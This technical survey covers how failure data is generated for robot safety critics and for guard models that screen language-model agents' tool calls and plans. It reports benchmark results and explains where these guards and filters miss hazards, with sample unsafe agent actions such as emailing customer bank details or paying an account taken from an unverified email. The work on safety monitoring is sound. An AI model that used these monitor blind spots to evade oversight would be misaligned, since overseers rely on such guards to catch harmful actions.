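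To train a safety critic, editors label a state that the agent reached in the recording as a failure instead of a goal. If they always chose a state from later in the same recording, every recording would end in failure. The critic would have no examples of an agent avoiding the hazard and might learn to always predict failure. Editors therefore also need to label recordings against constraints that the agent didn't violate.

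### AnySafe: any recorded image as a constraint

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to camera images. It extends the Latent Safety Filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which learns to avoid one kind of failure chosen before training. AnySafe instead lets a user supply an image of the situation to avoid, such as objects in a particular part of a table.

During training, the algorithm picks a random recorded image as the starting state and another as the constraint. The critic receives both and learns inside a world model, using the discounted reachability equation. Because the algorithm chooses the starting state and the constraint separately, some but not all combinations lead to violations. The critic can also learn from actions that the recording doesn't contain. In the moved-wall example, it could learn that harder braking avoids the crash, provided the world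 model has learned the effects of hard braking.

The margin function is

l(z, c) = −sim(z, c) − δ

where sim measures the similarity between the current state z and the constraint image c, from −1 to 1. The margin is negative when the two are similar enough to count as a failure, and δ sets how similar that is. If δ is −0.8, a similarity of 0.9 gives a margin of −0.1, and a similarity of 0.5 gives +0.3.

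The world model's representation is a poor basis for this comparison, because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network to make similarity reflect the relevant distances, such as those between objects on a table. They set δ with conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from labelled examples. They collect pairs of images that a user considers the same failure and choose δ to cover, for example, at least 90% of such pairs. The guarantee applies only to recognising failures that are already present and does not extend to predicting future ones.

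### Results for AnySafe

The first test resembled Nakamura and colleagues' navigation task, except that the simulated car had to avoid a circular area around a position shown in an image. The world model learned from 4,000 unlabeled recordings of random driving, but the network for comparing images used the car's true positions. Agrawal and colleagues compared the critic with a solution computed on a grid, using 50 constraint images.

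The reported figures imply that the flexible critic rated about 8% of unsafe states as safe and about 3% of safe states as unsafe. A critic trained for a single fixed obstacle had rates of about 4% and 3%. Although the flexible critic mistook unsafe states for safe ones more often, its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 92.4% of starting points, compared with 90.8% for the fixed one. Without the network for comparing images, the flexible critic rated almost half the unsafe states as safe.

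AnySafe then tested its filter on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. In 30 replayed sweeps toward regions shown in constraint images, the filter kept the objects outside the chosen distance more than 98% of the time. Three filters, each trained for one region, did worse because many of the constraint images didn't match any of their regions. When the image showed a place between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

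In both tests, the recordings already contained the situations that users later declared to be failures. The robot could safely practise sweeping objects into a corner of the table, for example, because this is harmless and counts as a failure only once someone forbids it. Agrawal and colleagues assume that every constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data. Like the Latent Safety Filter, AnySafe therefore doesn't cover a spill or crash that is missing from the recordings.

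## How are failures manufactured for language-model agents?

A language-model agent carries out requests by calling tools such as an email client, a file system or a payment service. It can fail by sending a confidential file to the wrong person or deleting the only copy of a database. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, notes that unsafe actions can change a system irreversibly. Restoring the system from a saved copy each time is so slow that collecting more than 10,000 examples is impractical. Researchers therefore use language models to imitate the tools or to write the failures.

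### The guard model as a critic

The counterpart of a safety critic is a guard model, usually a smaller language model that judges the agent's next action. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the guard's input as a state and an action, matching the critic's Q(s,a). The state consists of the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, and all earlier tool calls with their results, and the action is the next tool call. The guard labels the call safe or unsafe before it runs, so the system can block an unsafe call, as a safety filter would.

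The guards described here learn from labelled examples, without a Bellman update, so whoever labels the data must decide where the danger begins. That decision matters less for an agent than it would for a car. A car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s cannot stop in time, but an agent that has opened a confidential file can still refrain from sending it, so the guard can often wait until the harmful call itself to intervene.

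### Emulated tools

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces an agent's tools with a language model. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes a plausible result without running anything. For example, if a user asks the agent to free up disk space and it deletes the largest folder without checking the contents, the model only writes a message that the folder is gone.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) used ToolEmu to study when agents should stop. It describes its test set as 144 cases with 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk. The users' instructions are harmless but leave out important details, so the agent fails if it acts on an unjustified assumption. An adversarial version of the emulator also sets up circumstances that make failure more likely. In the disk-space example, it could make the largest folder hold the only copy of the user's photographs.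 Like the search methods described earlier, this finds more failures but overstates how often they occur.

Some emulated failures are unrealistic. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.8% of the failures identified with ToolEmu held up as real-world risks, and that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. ToolEmu is designed to test agents. If researchers instead used 100 such failures to train a guard without checking them, about 31 of the "unsafe" labels would be doubtful, and the guard might learn to block harmless calls.

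*MirrorGuard* describes language-model emulators that lose track of files the agent has created or invent parts of the system. Suppose an agent copies a folder to a backup drive and then deletes the original. If the emulator loses track of the backup, the safe deletion looks like data loss. An emulator can also hide a real loss by inventing a backup that the agent never made. *MirrorGuard* therefore combines the language model with a structured record of the system's state, which keeps the results consistent.

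*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests this ability directly. It gives a language model the state before a tool call and the code that implements the tool, then checks the new state and output that the model predicts. This measures accuracy when the rules are written down. The paper notes that environments with implicit rules need separate validation.

### Inserting risks into harmless plans

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safiron, a guard that checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. Its training data therefore needs only lists of intended actions, with no emulated tools. A generator called AuraGen gives a language model a description of an environment and its tools, and the model writes a user request and a harmless plan for carrying it out. A language model then rewrites the plan to include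 one of eight types of risk, such as a privacy violation or a financial loss.

AuraGen makes this change in four ways. For example, the harmless plan might be to open a sales database, write a report and email it to the finance team.

| Change to the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace one action | Email the report to an outside address |
| Replace several consecutive actions | Export customers' bank details and add them to the report before emailing it |
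| Abandon the task partway | Open the database, then delete its records |
| Take a harmful detour but keep the last action | Copy the customer list to a public folder, then email the finance team as planned |

A changed action can make the rest of the plan impossible. For example, an agent can't write a report from a database it has just deleted. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to score each altered plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense and whether the risk matches its label. Another criterion is whether an attacker would gain more than they lose from the harmful actions. That criterion suits deliberate harm better than blunders like those in ToolEmu, where nobody gains anything, so the filter may remove realistic accidents.

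Discarding plans with low scores helped little. A small classifier trained on people's decisions to keep or discard samples worked better. In a test with 4,000 training examples, the classifier raised Safiron's accuracy from 93.9% without filtering to 95.1%, and its accuracy at naming the type of risk from 55.6% to 60.2%.

### Training the guard

Safiron is a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate the correct answers in AuraGen's data, then continues with reinforcement learning. It earns 1 point for passing a harmless plan or for flagging a harmful one with the right type of risk, and half a point for flagging a harmful plan with the wrong type. Any other answer earns nothing, so passing a harmful plan scores the same as flagging a harmless one.

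The mix of training examples shifts the balance between these errors. Huang and colleagues found that changing the ratio of harmless to harmful plans from 3:1 to 1:4 raised detection of harmful plans by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the dataset from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only 2 to 5 points. They explain that a guard trained on few harmful examples tends to treat plans as harmless by default.

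### Safiron's results on its own benchmark

Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on Pre-Exec Bench, which contains 1,001 harmless and 671 harmful plans. Three human reviewers had to approve each pair of plans. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two columns and the number of plans of each kind.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
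| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | about 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | about 49% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | about 54% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | about 95% |

The general-purpose models flagged far too many plans by the benchmark's standard, but they hadn't learned that standard, while Safiron had trained on thousands of plans labelled similarly. The benchmark uses the same four kinds of change as AuraGen, and the model that wrote Safiron's training data is one of the eight that wrote the benchmark. The classifier that filtered the training data also learned from decisions made while building the benchmark. The last overlap can't explain much of the result, because Safiron's accuracy was already 93.9% without filtering.

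False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where harmful plans are rarer. If 100 of 10,000 plans were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Safiron would flag about 97 harmful plans and 660 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

A smaller test used two multi-agent systems. Two experts edited harmless AuraGen plans by hand to make them harmful, producing 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each system. With an adapter that converts plans to a standard format, Safiron's accuracy was above 90%, somewhat lower than on Pre-Exec Bench. Safiron can therefore recognise risks that people inserted, though the original plans came from AuraGen.

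### Guards tested on data from another source

When Zheng and colleagues tested Safiron on three other collections of agent behaviour, its accuracy fell by 32 to 42 points. The table compares this drop with results for two other guards. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a guard detects.

| Guard | Data like its training data | Data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% accuracy | 63.2% on ATBench, 53.5% on R-Judge, 52.6% on ASSE-Security |
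| BraveGuard | 82.4% accuracy (average of several versions) | 86.4% accuracy on ATBench (one version) |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% recall | 86% on RAS-Eval, 92% on Who&When |

Safiron's performance dropped on data that differed from its training data in two ways. The new data came from other sources, and it consisted of completed runs with the tools' responses, whereas Safiron had learned to judge plans. *BraveGuard* (2026) suggests that the second difference matters. Its guards were trained only on runs of an agent called OpenClaw, yet one still did well on ATBench, which records runs in a different format. A guard trained on complete runs may therefore handle a new source better than one trained only on plans.

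The result in *Trajectory Guard* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its two outside datasets consist mostly of harmful or faulty runs, so they hardly test for false alarms. A guard that flagged everything would have 100% recall on both.

### The same history with a different action

Zheng and colleagues train their own guard, StepGuard, on groups of related runs. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice when it finds a new account number in an unverified email. In one run, it pays the new account. Two others have the same history up to that point, but in one the agent refuses to pay, and in the other it points out the problem and continues safely. A separate run uses the same payment tool for an ordinary, harmless purpose.

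This gives the guard a safe and an unsafe action from the same state, as the braking example did for the critic at 11 m. The guard can't get the answer right just by noticing a suspicious email, because the email appears in the safe versions too. The harmless run discourages it from treating every payment as dangerous. Adding such runs raised StepGuard's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one benchmark.

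After learning from labelled examples, StepGuard correctly judged 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues narrowed this gap during reinforcement learning by giving more weight to whichever kind StepGuard was judging less accurately. It then correctly judged 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones. In a test with a working agent, this weighting let the agent complete 90.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 85.3% under ordinary reinforcement learning, while the success rate of attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

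The most independent test used 100 runs from an NVIDIA dataset, which people labelled by what the agent actually did. StepGuard classified 82 correctly: 44 of 50 unsafe runs and 38 of 50 safe ones. The guard from *AgentDoG* (2026), which also learned from synthetic runs, classified 57 correctly, although it had reached 88.7% on R-Judge. Zheng and colleagues don't report StepGuard's accuracy on new runs from its own generator, so the size of its drop in accuracy is unknown. With only 100 runs, StepGuard's 82% accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points.

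### Harm depends on context

The same tool call can be harmless or disastrous depending on the situation, whereas a wall is a hazard for every car. Deleting a folder is correct if the user wants it gone and has a backup, but the history may not mention either fact. If two users type the same request with different intentions, the guard receives the same input and must give the same answer to both. More training examples won't fix this, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

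People also seldom agree on what counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues define a harmful plan as one that violates predefined safety policies, so the people who write the policies decide which plans the guard is trained to treat as failures. The paper's eight types of risk include unfair bias and poor record-keeping, which another organisation might not want a guard to block.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they show no agreement. W was 0.10, which gave no evidence of agreement. The benchmarks covered different kinds of risk, so a model could do well on one and badly on another even if everyone agreed on what counts as harm. Still, the result means that a guard's score on one benchmark is weak evidence of its general safety.

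### Failures without a forbidden action

Some failures are omissions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decrypts a backup into a temporary file to restore missing invoices. The task requires this, but other programs can read the file, so the agent must delete it before finishing. If the agent stops without deleting it, a guard that only blocks forbidden calls will miss the failure.

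Such omissions are common in programming tasks. Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 56.9% omitted a necessary safety step and 30.0% contained a forbidden action. Another language model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Feng and colleagues trained a guard, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples. They first chose which safety steps the agent would omit, then had language models write a run to match, so nobody had to inspect the finished run to label it. On real runs, the guard found 57.5% of the missing steps and identified the complete set in 21.7% of cases. The best results among 14 existing models were 49.0% and 10.0%. Feng and colleagues don't report a score on synthetic runs, so it's unclear how much accuracy the guard lost on real ones.

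Two experienced software engineers reviewed the real runs and listed the steps the agent had missed. Their complete lists matched 82.2% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion and discarded ambiguous cases, which left 240 of the 360 candidates. This process made the benchmark's labels more reliable, but its scores don't show how the guard performs when the right answer is disputed.

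## What happens to the critic when the dynamics model is wrong?

A critic trained on imagined transitions learns the errors of the model that produced them. Suppose engineers train a dynamics model on recordings of a car braking on a dry road, where it decelerates at 6 m/s². The car then approaches a wall at 10 m/s on a damp road, where it decelerates at only 5 m/s². The model predicts a stopping distance of 100/12, or 8.3 m, but the car needs 10 m. A critic trained in this model places the hazard boundary 8.3 m from the wall and makes a false-safe error at every distance between 8.3 m and 10 m. If the car starts braking 9 m from the wall, the model predicts that it will stop with 0.7 m to spare, but it hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

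The gap between the predicted and actual stopping distances widens with speed. At 20 m/s, the model predicts 33.3 m, but the car needs 40 m. If the model had instead learned a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², the critic would label some safe states unsafe. At 10 m/s, the car would start braking 12.5 m from the wall when 10 m was enough.

More rollouts from the same model don't help, because every rollout that brakes fully from 9 m ends in a safe stop. Extra rollouts only bring the critic closer to 8.3 m, where it would score perfectly on a fresh set. PROCO's worst-case update wouldn't help either if all five of its models had learned 6 m/s² from the same recordings. One real stop on the damp road would reveal the error, and it could be made far from any wall. Such a safe test isn't possible when the relevant dynamics occur only near the failure, as when a stack of blocks begins to topple.

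Taking the maximum over actions amplifies a world model's optimism bias and can mislead a critic even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose a driver can brake or swerve, and either action would end with a safety margin of −1. If the model predicts −2.5 for braking and +0.5 for swerving, the critic takes the higher value and rates the state as safe, though neither action is. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimisation tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model overrates. It adds that a value function trained on imagined data can keep the model's biases even if nobody uses the model afterwards.

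### Values of states that can't exist

A model can also predict a state that no real machine could reach. Suppose a model trained only on safe driving predicts that a car travelling at 10 m/s, 2 m from a thin barrier, will be 3 m beyond it half a second later. A labelling rule that checks only the predicted position will not record a collision. The critic's value for the far side of the barrier is arbitrary, because no recording corrects it. If that value is +4, the undiscounted reachability update for the car in front of the barrier gives min{2, 4} = +2, which counts as safe.

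Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call such values hallucinated in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. They studied Dyna, a family of algorithms that update a value function with both real and simulated transitions. Their hallucinated value hypothesis is that learning suffers when the algorithm updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

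The first test used BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. The model was perfect except that it predicted the agent could enter the border. All values started at 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal, and no experience could correct the values of the border cells. Three algorithms that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states spread these high values to the cells beside the border. Their agents then headed for the border instead of the goal.

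The remedy uses a predecessor model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the state that came before. The algorithm starts from a real state s, imagines a state ŝ that lies n steps earlier, and moves the value of the imagined state and action towards

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿ · max over a′ of Q(s,a′)

where r̂ is the predicted reward at each step. The imagined state thus learns from a real one, never the other way round. In BorderWorld, this kept the false values away from the real cells, and the agent collected far more reward.

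Aminmansour and colleagues then used models learned from 100,000 recorded transitions, without adding errors. On two of three standard tasks, the three vulnerable algorithms did worse than a learner with no model, while the predecessor method did better. Updating the models during training didn't reliably solve the problem. An agent drawn to a state by a falsely high value eventually gathers data that corrects the model, but a falsely low value keeps the agent away, as happens when a safety critic wrongly labels a state unsafe.

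In training a safety critic, the predecessor method can spread warnings backwards only from real states already known to be dangerous, and the data may not include such states. It also doesn't correct biased dynamics. If a car has stopped just short of the wall, a backward model that has learned a braking rate of 6 m/s² will calculate that the car was travelling at 10 m/s about 8.3 m away. The critic will then learn that this earlier state is safe, even though a crash is unavoidable from it.

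### Treating disagreement as danger

UNISafe instead keeps the robot away from states where the model is unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate the problem using a world model whose training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the imagined actions took the car into that area, the next predicted image showed it back in a safe place.

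UNISafe trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. Its uncertainty score u is the entropy, or spread, of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the score is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If each makes a narrow but different prediction, the score is high. The margin function then becomes

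min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a scaling factor. With κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.8, a state with l = +0.6 gets a margin of −0.3 and counts as a failure. The critic learns through the usual reachability equation to avoid both visible failures and states where the ensemble disagrees.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which AnySafe also uses to choose its threshold. Suppose engineers score 99 held-out recordings and want a threshold that a new recording's score will exceed at most 10% of the time. They choose the 90th smallest score. If the new recording comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. This requires the recordings to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.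 Successive moments within a recording don't meet this condition, so UNISafe gives one score to each whole recording.

The guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags familiar behaviour as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how often the filter misses a hazard, because the calibration data contains no examples of unfamiliar behaviour.

In a driving test, the critic was trained on 1,000 safe recordings that never entered the forbidden area. It rated 5% of unsafe states as safe and 7% of safe states as unsafe. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states rated safe to 57%. The test favoured UNISafe because the forbidden area was also the unfamiliar one. The critic would have rated a harmless area missing from the recordings as just as dangerous.

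In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Disagreement only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
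| UNISafe with a score that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The third row is the most relevant to manufactured failures. Without recorded failures, treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous reduced the failure rate only from 41% to 28%. Adding recorded failures reduced it to 20%, so uncertainty helped but was not a full substitute for examples of failure.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

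Disagreement between networks mainly shows where data is sparse, so it can miss bias in the data. On the damp road, every network would have learned 6 m/s² from plentiful recordings of dry roads, so they would all agree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be biased even in situations that UNISafe classifies as familiar.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a second reason for misplaced agreement among ensemble members. They studied the recurrent world models used in Dreamer, a widely used family of algorithms that learn from imagined rollouts in latent space. On four simulated control tasks, they ran the models forward for 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states, then replayed the actions in the simulator. The error in the robot's predicted body position grew from both kinds of starting state. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed low in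 rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same low level.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's rollouts drift towards familiar parts of the latent space. An imagined robot that has lost its balance might drift back into an ordinary stride, where the networks agree because they were trained on many strides. The evidence for this drift comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. The models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

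UNISafe's score can still be useful despite these results, because its critic uses the worst margin along a rollout. A single step of strong disagreement can therefore mark the rollout as unsafe, even if the disagreement then fades. A rollout that starts in a familiar state and gradually departs from reality is more dangerous, because the disagreement may never cross the threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

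Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the critic unchanged and adjust the filter's threshold during operation. Their method, ACoFi, uses a version of conformal prediction that doesn't require exchangeable data. After each step, the algorithm checks whether the outcome fell outside the predicted range and updates its working error rate:

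α at the next step = α now + λ(target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.04, which usually widens the next range, and each success raises α by 0.01. The two balance when one outcome in five is a miss. If α starts at 0.2, the average miss rate is within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000, however the data changes.

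ACoFi applies this to the critic's overestimates. After each action, it uses the next observation to compute the critic's training target under the discounted reachability equation. If the critic's original score Q(s,a) was higher than this target, the difference counts as an error. The filter computes a high quantile q of past errors and, when γ is close to 1, requires the task policy's action to score roughly q above the usual threshold. On the damp road, for example, the critic scores full braking from 9 m at +0.7. Half a second later the car is 4.6 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s, which the critic scores at −0.1. ACoFi would record an error of about 0.7 and raise the required score, but too late for this approach to the wall.

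In a simulated navigation task with images, unsafe steps fell from 140 per 1,000 with a fixed-threshold filter to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target miss rate. The robot reached about one goal per run with either filter and almost six without one. But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned critic's value was too low, whether or not the robot collided with anything. The theoretical guarantee also concerns the critic's value. A critic that rated a state as safe when failure was unavoidable would therefore make both the measured result and the guarantee look better.

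### The slippery-zone test

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested these methods on a model error they introduced deliberately. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. With the existing filters, the car hit the obstacle it was supposed to avoid.

UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the slippery zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the collision. A map of the scores across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the zone and the rest of the area. All the networks had learned from recordings at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

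ACoFi's score was zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic rated each new state at least as highly as it had predicted. ACoFi uses the new observation only through the critic's rating, so it compares the critic's prediction with the same critic's later rating. For example, a critic that gave every state the value +1 would never produce an error while the margin stayed above 1, even if the car was heading for a crash.

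### Correcting for observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the world model's prediction directly with what happens. At each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent distances into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest value the critic gives to any of them:

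V̄ = min of V(z) over all z within the radius of the predicted state

In the braking example, suppose the car is 14 m from the wall and the task policy would hold its speed for another half second. The model correctly predicts that the car would then be 9 m away at 10 m/s, and the faulty critic gives this state a value of +0.7. Suppose also that earlier braking has produced a search radius of 0.5, with a metre and a metre per second counted as equal distances. The search then includes a car 8.7 m away at 10.4 m/s. The critic gives that state −0.3, so the filter makes the car brake at 14 m, where it can still stop.

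With a radius of 0.3, the lowest value would be +0.1 and the filter would let the car continue into a doomed state. The correction adds a safety buffer around the prediction but doesn't move the critic's boundary to the right place. If the buffer is too large, the search may find latent states that don't match any real situation. Cao and Bansal therefore use conformal prediction on whole recordings to cap the radius. They start each run at the cap and reduce the radius once there is enough data.

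The theorem limits how often the real prediction error exceeds the radius. With the simulation settings, the limit for a 200-step run is about 38% of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 95%. With the hardware settings, the limit is more than 45% of steps, with a probability of at least 75%. These limits are weak, and they apply to prediction errors, not failures. They also assume that the robot's behaviour resembles the calibration recordings, which may not hold once the filter starts making recovery movements that those recordings lack.

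### Results in simulation and on a real robot

In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which showed failures. With no added disturbance, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the other methods.

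The team next made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time steps or giving it delayed images. UNISafe then had the lowest failure rate but left many episodes unfinished, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the safety policy until the robot stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the Latent Safety Filter, though it left more episodes unfinished than before. An unfinished episode does less harm than a broken vase, so the better choice between UNISafe and the new filter depends on how serious a failure is.

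UNISafe thus flagged too little in the slippery zone and too much beside the vase. Cao and Bansal suggest that the many kinds of contact in the arm's task made the networks disagree more often. In both cases, the score measured disagreement between the networks, which was a poor guide to the model's error.

The hardware experiment used a robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The training data contained 350 successful and 150 failed throws. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful action sequences under every combination of three conditions and four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter would prevent the failures without spoiling the successful throws.

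| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | All four filters rescued a substantial number |
| Sudden, forceful throws | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, the other two very few |
| Images delayed by 10 steps | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued the most, and the next best rescued half as many |

UNISafe probably failed on delayed images because each old image still looked familiar, so its networks' predictions agreed. Because the replays used fixed actions, UNISafe also couldn't stall as it had in simulation. With only 20 failed throws per condition, small differences between filters would mean little, but a twofold difference is harder to attribute to chance.

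The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but it is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. A more basic limitation is that it can react only to errors it has already observed, so if the first large error is the failure itself, only the filter's initial caution can help.

### Can engineers predict where a model will fail?

A more hopeful result comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They argue that world models go wrong mainly where their training data is sparse, and that signals inside the model can reveal these places. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals:

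- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its computation
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise

All three signals rose with the real prediction error on 9,000 held-out sequences. Hansen and Wang also used the signals to choose which actions to try next in the simulator, so that new data came from where the model was weak. With 50 real trajectories, they adapted the model to environments it had never seen. This could correct the dynamics model before a safety critic is trained. But the model may well be weakest near failures, so outside a simulator the method could steer a robot towards the accidents it is meant to avoid.

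These findings are compatible with the slippery-zone test because the two studies examined different errors. Hansen and Wang's held-out sequences came from the training tasks, with the same physics, so the model was wrong mostly where it had little training data. In the slippery zone, the model had plenty of training data for similar positions and actions, but under different physics. No recording showed a slippery surface, but the model's input may not reveal this gap, so its internal signals may stay low. *MEND* (2026), which looks for errors in individual patches of a predicted scene, may also miss this kind of error, since a car moving at normal speed looks entirely valid.

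Direct comparison with new images can also miss errors. Hansen and Wang describe a model that encoded an unfamiliar maze as a familiar one, with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls in the wrong ones. If the encoder makes the same mistake at every step, the predicted and observed latent states can agree while both are wrong, and Cao and Bansal's filter would probably detect no error.

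The difference from *Biased Dreams* may come from the length of the rollouts or the type of model. Hansen and Wang's sequences lasted 24 frames, while Berger and colleagues ran a recurrent model for 50 steps and found that uncertainty was informative at first but not later. To separate these explanations, researchers could test both types of model at several rollout lengths, with sparse and plentiful data, and with unchanged and altered physics. They would also need to count how many of a critic's false-safe errors each signal catches while the robot can still avoid failure. Both studies measured prediction error instead, and a large error in the background of an image may affect a critic less than a small error in a car's speed.

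## Does the critic learn the hazard or the marks of the generator?

A generator with accurate dynamics can still mislead a critic. If its examples look different from real ones and most of them are failures, the critic can fit the training labels by recognising which examples are synthetic. Suppose a car's sensor reports the distance to a wall to the nearest 10 cm, while a dynamics model predicts distances such as 5.83 m. The critic can use the extra digit to identify synthetic examples, even though the digit has nothing to do with danger.

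### How a critic can score 100% and miss every real failure

Suppose engineers train a car's safety critic on 9,000 real safe states and 1,000 synthetic unsafe ones. A critic that rates every synthetic state unsafe and every real state safe scores 100% on the training data and on held-out examples from the same mixture. But a car on the road encounters only real states, so this critic never warns of a crash.

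Adding 1,000 synthetic safe states cuts the accuracy of the rule "synthetic states are unsafe" to 10,000 out of 11,000, or 91%. The critic would score the same by rating every state as safe. To do better, it has to use features that separate safe synthetic states from unsafe ones, such as the car's distance and speed.

| What the critic rates as unsafe | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy with synthetic safe states added | Real failures found |
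|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 91% | None |
| Every synthetic state | 100% | 91% | None |
| Only synthetic states from which the car can't stop | 100% | 100% | None |
| All states from which the car can't stop | 100% | 100% | All |

The added states don't guarantee a useful critic, because the critic could fit all 11,000 examples while checking distance and speed only in states that look synthetic. This rule might even be easier to learn. Every real state in the data is safe, so a critic that recognises a doubtful state as real can label it safe. Running the real recordings through the generator too would remove this hint, since every example would then carry the generator's marks. But only a real failure in the training data would contradict the rule.

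### Do current methods encourage the shortcut?

PROCO keeps only imagined rollouts that violate the safety constraint, which seems to encourage the critic to recognise imagined data instead of the hazard, although the critic also sees recorded real states relabelled as unsafe. Even without the relabelling, Xue and colleagues cut FISOR's average cost by about 90%. A critic that had learned only to recognise imagined data would not have changed the policy's behaviour in real states.

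The critic could have learned to rate all unusual actions as dangerous, because PROCO's one-step rollouts start from recorded states and only their noisy actions look unusual. Such a critic would keep the policy close to the recordings. But the policy that only imitated the recordings had more than four times the average cost, so this rule probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A direct test would change only whether the critic also trains on rollouts without violations, but Xue and colleagues didn't run one.

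*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) used similarly one-sided data to train a detector that recognises failures in progress from video. It transferred the robot's motion from a recorded failure, such as dropping a reel, to the scene of a successful attempt, and a world model generated the resulting video. The detector trained on 105 real moments of failure, 128 synthetic ones and 233 real moments without failure. Every synthetic moment counted as a failure, so a detector that flagged all the synthetic moments and no real ones would have been right in 361 of the 466 cases, or 77%.

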